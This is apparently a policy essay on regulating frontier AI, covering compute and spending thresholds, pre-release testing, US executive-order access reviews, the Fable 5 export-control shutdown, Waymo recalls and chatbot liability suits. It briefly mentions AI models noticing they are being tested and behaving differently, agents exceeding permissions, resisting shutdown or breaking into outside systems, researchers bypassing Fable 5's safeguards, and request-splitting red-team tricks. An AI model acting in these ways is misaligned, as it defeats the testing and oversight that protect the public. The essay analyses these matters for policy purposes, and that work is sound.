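Running a model can use a very large amount of compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. Once users have generated three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, running it has used as much compute as training it did. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 44 trillion tokens.

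A threshold based on the total compute used to run a model would mostly measure popularity, so it would cover a homework helper with enough users. The compute spent on a single task is probably a better sign of danger, because it shows how much work someone is having the model do on one problem. But only the company running the model can see this figure, and a user can hide it by dividing the task between several accounts.

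Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting deployed models, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Ansari therefore recommends keeping training thresholds as a first filter, with other rules for what happens after training.

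### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company rather than the model. Their sample law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

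Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker, because it keeps changing its systems and has to keep defending them. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so much of the regulation applies to the bank as a whole.

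They also describe risks that rules about individual models would miss. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method and use it to build its own powerful model. A developer that vets its staff poorly might employ someone who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models, each below a compute threshold, might work together on a task and be more dangerous than one large model. A company might have both a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Testing each separately wouldn't reveal what they could do together.

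These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but a law with a compute trigger can do that too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this combination as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already imposes some company-wide duties by requiring large developers to describe their internal governance and how they protect unreleased weights. It has no equivalent requirement for secret training methods, and its framework doesn't cover groups of small models.

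A company-wide duty would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and its own framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any of their systems, and also between those reports if they made a major decision that might introduce one.

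A spending trigger has measurement problems too. Accountants would have to decide how much of a chip's cost to count as research when the chip also serves customers, and which salaries to include. Companies might split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that the tricks would be easy to spot among so few companies. The state laws already count affiliates' revenue to prevent this kind of splitting.

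### How existing laws combine the two

Under the American state laws, the full set of duties depends on both a model's compute and its developer's revenue. The revenue condition spares small firms the cost of a full framework, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A new company might raise several billion dollars, spend it all on training and sell nothing. California would impose only the basic duties on it, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it.

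The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines the approaches differently. As *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described it in July 2026, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with revenue of $50 million that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The revenue threshold is low enough to include many companies that SB 53 treats as small, but a company with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements.

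The EU assigns the extra duties regardless of a company's size. A small developer whose model passes 10^25 operations has the same basic obligations as Google, although its maximum fine may be smaller. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, which makes up for some of the weaknesses of using compute as the test, if it notices those models in time.

### Small firms with specialised models

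A spending trigger is least effective against dangerous models that cost little to build. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3's final training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. If other companies can build comparable models for a few times that amount, a $1 billion trigger will miss nearly all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the frontier. They suggest that governments would then have to invest heavily in protecting society from misuse, and that the leading developers would still need special rules.

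California's definition also leaves out specialised models, because it covers only models that learn from broad data and can perform a wide range of tasks. A model that designs only proteins would fall outside it even if its training used enough compute to meet the law's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law has a similar limit. It counts only spending on AI with broad intellectual abilities, so a biotechnology company could spend $5 billion on specialised models and still not qualify. The Californian legislature recognised part of the problem in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

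Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is one such system that falls far below the thresholds. The non-profit Arc Institute released it in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations under the formula. That is less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about 2% of California's. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, but no compute-based law required them to.

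President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. Evo 2 would have exceeded it more than twentyfold. A lower threshold for one field is easy to add to a law, and it affects far fewer developers than lowering the general threshold would.

A law could instead base its trigger on what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. A trigger based on training data avoids this problem, since a developer knows before training starts whether it is using restricted pathogen data. But neither a data trigger nor the lower compute threshold would have covered MegaSyn, the program that learned mainly from a public database of drug-like molecules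 and listed 40,000 toxins in a few hours on an old laptop.

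## Testing models before release

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so someone has to test the model itself. The best time to do this is before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

### How a release check works

Testers start by looking for dangerous abilities. For hacking, they might put a copy of a real program on an isolated computer, ask the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds. For biology, they can use written questions like those in the data-filtering experiments, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory task with the model and with only a search engine. They should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals hide what it could do for someone who bypassed them. They should also give it the tools and time a serious attacker would have.

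They then test the safeguards. These include the refusals the developer trained into the model, and classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that screen requests and replies. Teams of specialists, called red teams, try to get the forbidden help, for instance by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts.

Testers compare the results with a threshold, the level of ability above which an ordinary release would be too risky. It helps to set the threshold before testing, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

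The last step is to decide what to do with the model:

| Dangerous ability | Safeguards | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Ordinary | Release |
| Above the threshold | Withstand the red team | Release with the safeguards on, and keep watching |
| Above the threshold | Fail, or nobody has tested them | Restrict to vetted users, or withhold |

A restriction works only while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls.

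### Claude Mythos and early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to restrict access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, Anthropic (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally good model.

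The plan depends on timing. A flaw is most useful to an attacker before the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. If both happen before a similar model reaches the public, that model's release does much less damage.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). For defenders, the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking them, telling the software's makers and getting fixes written. Anthropic later began moving its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws.

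In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and points out that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also objects that Anthropic won't release the details that would let others check its figures.

The low number of fixes is the more serious problem for the policy, because a list of ten thousand unrepaired flaws protects nobody and would be very useful to a thief. Whether Mythos was uniquely good matters less, although it affects how long a head start defenders can expect. That head start may be short, since the Firefox attacks described earlier needed only an open-weight model.

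### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Mythos also changed US policy. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that Mythos partly inspired a draft order on AI safety that President Trump then backed away from. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over worries about American competitiveness and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

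Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, sets up the following arrangement:

- Security agencies develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
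- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access in order to protect critical infrastructure.
- A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concluded that developers kept control over when to release models publicly.

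The 30 days come before trusted partners get access, and the order doesn't specify how much longer the public must wait. The trigger is also limited to hacking. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model, unless the agencies have since gone beyond the order's text.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government's own systems would also become a target because they would store sensitive details about the most capable models.

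### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, along with a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the department applied export controls barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

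The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* links the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same work and that defenders did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

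The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the talks aimed to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

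Anthropic also trained new classifiers, which the federal testing centre tried to defeat. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic says the classifiers block 99.9% of attempts that use the techniques Amazon found. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Real attempts aren't independent, because a reworded version of a blocked trick will probably fail again, while a new trick may work nearly every time. A company that runs its own model can also notice and close an account that fails hundreds of times.

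Anthropic expected the stronger classifiers to flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and CyberScoop wrote that Fable 5 would probably become harder to use for defence.

### Who decides on access

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it began with a small group of partners instead and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that statement and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

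In mid-July the administration launched its clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government was now choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access. Under the order, the clearinghouse deals only with software flaws and fixes, so approving access would considerably expand its role.

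The White House disputes this account. An official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that companies choose whether to take part in tests and meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

OpenAI's public statement establishes that the government asked for a delay and that the company complied. It is stronger evidence than CNBC's anonymous sources. Nobody has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. But the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw a product two weeks before OpenAI made its choice, so the company probably had little freedom to refuse.

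Critics with different politics have reached this conclusion. The progressive Center for American Progress calls the system voluntary "in name only", and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, describes it as de facto preapproval. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority. That seems right about the order, but the government already had export-control law to fall back on. The Atlantic Council considers this law a poor fit because it normally targets defined uses, such as developing a weapon, rather than taking a whole service offline.

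The arrangement lacks much of what makes ordinary licensing tolerable for companies, such as published criteria and the right to appeal against a refusal.

A review of American models also can't hold back foreign ones. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CNBC says has largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned that other countries would not follow American rules.

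### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, an official confirmed without giving details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the government had classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework itself, which it did not publish. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

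A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (2026) reported that open-weight models fall outside the review altogether, which would be a large gap. But in mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the public still did not know which models were covered. He also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

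Attempts to obtain the text have mostly failed. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

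Test questions are worth keeping secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and because a detailed description of a dangerous ability might help an attacker. These reasons don't apply to the rules for using the results. The Atlantic Council proposes keeping some technical details classified but publishing the abilities that trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to justify a ban, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. It would also require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before an emergency ban. Congress would see the finding within 48 hours, and the ban would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

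### The federal testing centre

The government's established model tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has tested models under agreements with developers, but it can't order a company to do anything.

The US centre is small and in disarray. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its director left within days of arriving in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had only an acting director since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

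Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

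Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings. Others think the centre might gain influence and money. Both could happen, but if the centre does not publish its results, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered them.

The Atlantic Council would put the centre in charge of testing and let the Commerce Department restrict a model only after the centre issued a written finding. This would separate judging whether a model is dangerous from deciding whether to restrict it. But it would also give developers a reason to share less, because what they disclosed could lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council therefore advises against basing the review thresholds on information that companies volunteer.

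### Is safety a property of the model?

Even an independent, well-funded centre might be testing for the wrong thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argue that it makes little sense to call a model safe or unsafe without knowing how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email that tells an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. A colleague could send the same text for ordinary reasons. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails like this for anyone.

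"AI Safety Is Not a Model Property" concludes that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where there is more context about how its output is being used. For example, an email provider can scan the attachment in a phishing email, and a browser can warn about the link.

Finding software flaws fits the argument well, because attackers and defenders want the same analysis of the same program. Project Glasswing reduced the danger of Mythos by controlling who used it and when, without making the model less capable.

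Tests can still reveal abilities that are worth knowing about regardless of who uses the model. If a model can find unknown flaws in every major operating system, software makers need to prepare for many more flaws to be discovered, and other developers will probably have similar models before long. A test can establish that a model has this ability without predicting what any user will do. Learning that a model can write a persuasive email is much less informative, since millions of people can already do that.

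Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for such tests. They recommend that red teams focus on warning early of what attackers will soon be able to do, and that evaluators measure how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a government may do with a worrying result. Such a result can justify warning defenders and giving them early access to the model. To justify a ban, officials also need to show that withholding the model would significantly hinder attackers.

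In the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's researchers showed that the model's safeguards had failed. But if Anthropic was right that rival models offered the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 gave very little protection. The government published no evidence that would settle whether they did.

### What tests miss

Fable 5's weakness became known only after release. Outsiders often find problems that a developer's testers missed, because there are many more outsiders and they try things nobody thought to test.

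Testers can also underestimate a model's ability by not trying often enough. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts to exploit a certain flaw. A tester who runs it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one. Hackers can make repeated attempts cheaply because a computer can check whether each one worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to check each attempt in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive.

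Users can also add abilities after the test by connecting the model to new tools, using more computing power on each task or, as in the data-filtering experiments, supplying documents that were not in its training data. A test of the model alone would miss these added abilities.

Results from tests before release may also be a poor guide to how useful or risky a model turns out to be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an "evaluation gap". Tests can overstate risk because a test computer usually has nobody watching it, whereas a real company may have staff who notice an intruder. They can also understate risk, because a skilled criminal can correct a model's mistakes. Project Glasswing had the same problem on the defensive side, since the number of flaws found was a poor measure of how much safer the software had become.

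Some models can also tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently as a result.

Because of these weaknesses, tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. If a model breaks into a well-defended system, testers know it can do so, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools, different prompts or more time. A single review of up to 30 days can therefore give a useful warning but can't certify that a model is safe, so developers need to keep testing after release.

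### Which cases a release test can reach

Testing before release is best suited to the risk of AI-aided cyberattacks. Testers can measure success directly, only a few companies need to take part, and the flaws the model finds during testing are the ones defenders need to fix. Testing does little about attacks that depend on ordinary abilities, such as writing a phishing email.

Testing before release also suits biological weapons, for a different reason. Very few people have a lawful need for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so withholding it doesn't affect most users, and a release can't be undone if it goes wrong. But testers can't ask a novice to make a real pathogen, so they rely on written questions and harmless substitutes. Early access also helps defenders less than it does with hacking, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a program. The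 decision to restrict or withhold a model therefore matters more.

Testers can check whether an AI agent tends to exceed its permissions or resist a shutdown. The results may not hold when a company gives the agent different tools and wider access. A check at release also comes too late to prevent anything the agent does during development, such as breaking into outside systems during a test.

The developer of an image generator can test whether it will undress a real person in a photograph. A chatbot's developer can simulate long conversations with a suicidal user and have clinicians judge the replies. Both tests are worth doing, but a review that looks only at hacking would not include them.

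Testing before release is least useful for catching the biased hiring tool. A general-purpose model doesn't rank applicants until a company builds a hiring product on it. Testers could give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, which might reveal crude bias, but they can't know what data the company will add or how employers will use the scores.

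## Product safety law and liability

Product safety law deals with how a finished product affects its users and bystanders, whereas a test before release examines a model largely on its own. Governments applied this law to cars, toys and medicines long before anyone sold AI. It has four main tools.

| Tool | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Before the public uses the product | Driverless taxis in California |
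| General safety duty | From the first sale, without an official's permission | Most consumer goods in the EU |
| Monitoring and recall | When faults appear in use | Car recalls |
| Compensation for defects | After someone suffers harm | A lawsuit by an injured customer |

Approval is slow and expensive, so governments mostly reserve it for products that could kill people before anyone noticed a fault. They can also approve a product only for certain conditions. An early permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let the driverless taxi company Waymo operate in parts of two counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. The California DMV (2025) later proposed requiring each manufacturer to certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared.

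The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, sets a general requirement that consumer products be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use, unless more specific EU rules already cover the risk. The manufacturer analyses the risks itself, keeps technical records and investigates complaints. If it learns that a product is dangerous, it must correct the problem, warn customers and tell the authorities. In a recall, it must normally offer customers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund.

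The regulation's preamble mentions mental health risks from connected products, especially for children, a concern that would apply well to chatbots. But the regulation defines a product as an "item", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers software sold without a device.

Other EU monitoring rules clearly cover software. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). These reports can help defenders whether or not the attacker used AI.

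### Waymo's recalls

A regulator can act on what an AI product does without examining the model inside it, as with driverless cars. American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with defects that appear later. California also requires a permit for driverless cars.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Its report to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles. The report describes the defect by the cars' behaviour, and NHTSA did not need to know which of the model's weights produced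 it. The cars might enter construction zones and drive through at speed, because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too, where the DMV has no authority. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

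Waymo filed two more federal recalls on 19 November, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered 11 times since the start of October without a collision or injury. Waymo is still working on a fix and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Waymo had finished the software update for that recall on 6 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

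A regulator can spot dangerous behaviour much more easily than it can confirm that an update has fixed it. In December 2025, Waymo reported a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes drive off while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). The company said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began investigating that fix a year later because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. An inspector can check a replaced brake by looking at the new part, but to check a fix to an AI driver, someone has to put the car through the same rare situation many times or wait for it to happen on the road.

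### What the crash figures cover

Despite these failures, Waymo has a very good record on injuries. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, found much the same. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the study excluded minor scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin,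 where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's claim about city streets is hard to dismiss because two analyses with different methods support it.

But Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so its headline figures can't show whether the cars are safer than people on the roads where the DMV intervened. A fleet with a low average crash rate can also still have a specific fault. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so when one misreads a row of cones, others are likely to do so as well, whereas human drivers don't all make the same mistake at the same time.

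The freeway ban might even cause injuries if passengers switch to cars with human drivers. Nobody has published the data to check this. The main argument for the ban is that it protects people working in construction zones, who did not choose to take part in the experiment.

Regulating a product by its behaviour only works if someone outside the company can observe that behaviour. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS notes that self-driving car companies must report crashes and not miles, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. Chatbots are harder to observe than cars, because crashes happen in public and a chatbot's conversations usually stay on the company's servers.

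### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer often doesn't need to test the new device on patients first.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

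Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices in the sample but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, and Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch devices too early.

The study can't show that trials would have prevented the recalls. Large companies sell more units and have better systems for collecting complaints, so they may find more of their faults, while a device that few people use may never be recalled. The timing of the recalls is more persuasive, because a fault that appears within months was probably there when the FDA cleared the device, and a test on patients would have had a fair chance of finding it.

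### Software under the EU's new liability rules

Recalls protect future users but do little for people who are already hurt. Since 1985, EU law has let people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A new Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December that year to put it into national law.

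Many EU countries will probably be late in writing the new Product Liability Directive into national law. With less than four months to go before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another 12 countries had drafted laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany was one of the 12, but *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps and AI from the 9th, which suggests that Germany has since acted. At least three countries, and probably four, have therefore finished, though others may have done so in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, victims can't normally rely on the directive against a private company, so their courts will have to work with the old law.

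The claimant has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. Damage includes injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data.

An injured customer can seldom explain how an AI model went wrong, so the directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

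Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would give little help to an AI developer that never ran a known test for the problem, although even experts can't fully predict what a model will do. Countries may drop this defence, as Finland has long done.

The directive doesn't cover several kinds of harm. Discrimination is one, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has to rely on discrimination law and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Invasion of privacy by itself is another, so many victims of sexual deepfakes can't claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. A family could claim under the directive if an agent wiped its photos, but a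 company could not claim for a wiped customer database.

### Chatbots in American courts

In the United States, the first dispute about chatbots was whether they are products. American courts have generally refused to apply product liability to ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two readers who sued the publisher of a mushroom guide after relying on it and becoming seriously ill. If a chatbot's replies are like the text of a book, its developer has a similar defence.

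*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested that defence. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a role-playing chatbot service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

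In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused the death, and other courts don't have to follow Conway's reasoning.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises those remaining questions. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the system never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

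American courts often judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Here the parents can point to obvious alternatives, such as ending the conversation or bringing in a person. If their account of the flags is right, OpenAI could detect the danger while the product was in use, and the dispute is about what it should have done next.

Causation is harder for the parents to prove. They have to show that their son would probably have lived if the design had been safer, and overcome the traditional view that a suicide is an independent act that breaks the chain of responsibility. Courts make exceptions to that view inconsistently.

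OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. This last argument seems the weakest, because any company with a popular chatbot can foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms. The argument about his history is much stronger, because even with logs of what ChatGPT told him, nobody can know for certain what he would have done without it.

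State governments can avoid part of this difficulty. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

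A state that accuses a chatbot company of misleading the public generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused any particular death. It can also seek an order that changes the product for every user, while a family's lawsuit may end in a private payment. But a company could defeat such a claim by being more candid about the dangers, without making the product much safer.

### When the threat of a lawsuit deters

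The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and rules before it:

- who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it, the company or the regulator
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether victims would actually sue
- how much each system costs to run.

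Liability usually has two advantages over regulation. A developer knows its product better than an official does, and courts deal only with the accidents that happen, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. Regulation has the advantage when a developer couldn't pay for all the harm it caused or might escape being sued. Shavell concluded that using both together is often best.

The amount a company can expect to pay in a year is roughly:

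expected payment = chance of the accident × chance of a successful claim × the harm or the company's worth, whichever is smaller

Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year, even if every claim succeeds. Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk for $200 million a year. Society would gain five times what the safeguard costs, but buying it would leave the developer $150 million a year worse off. If claims had only an even chance of success, the developer's expected loss would fall to $25 million a year.

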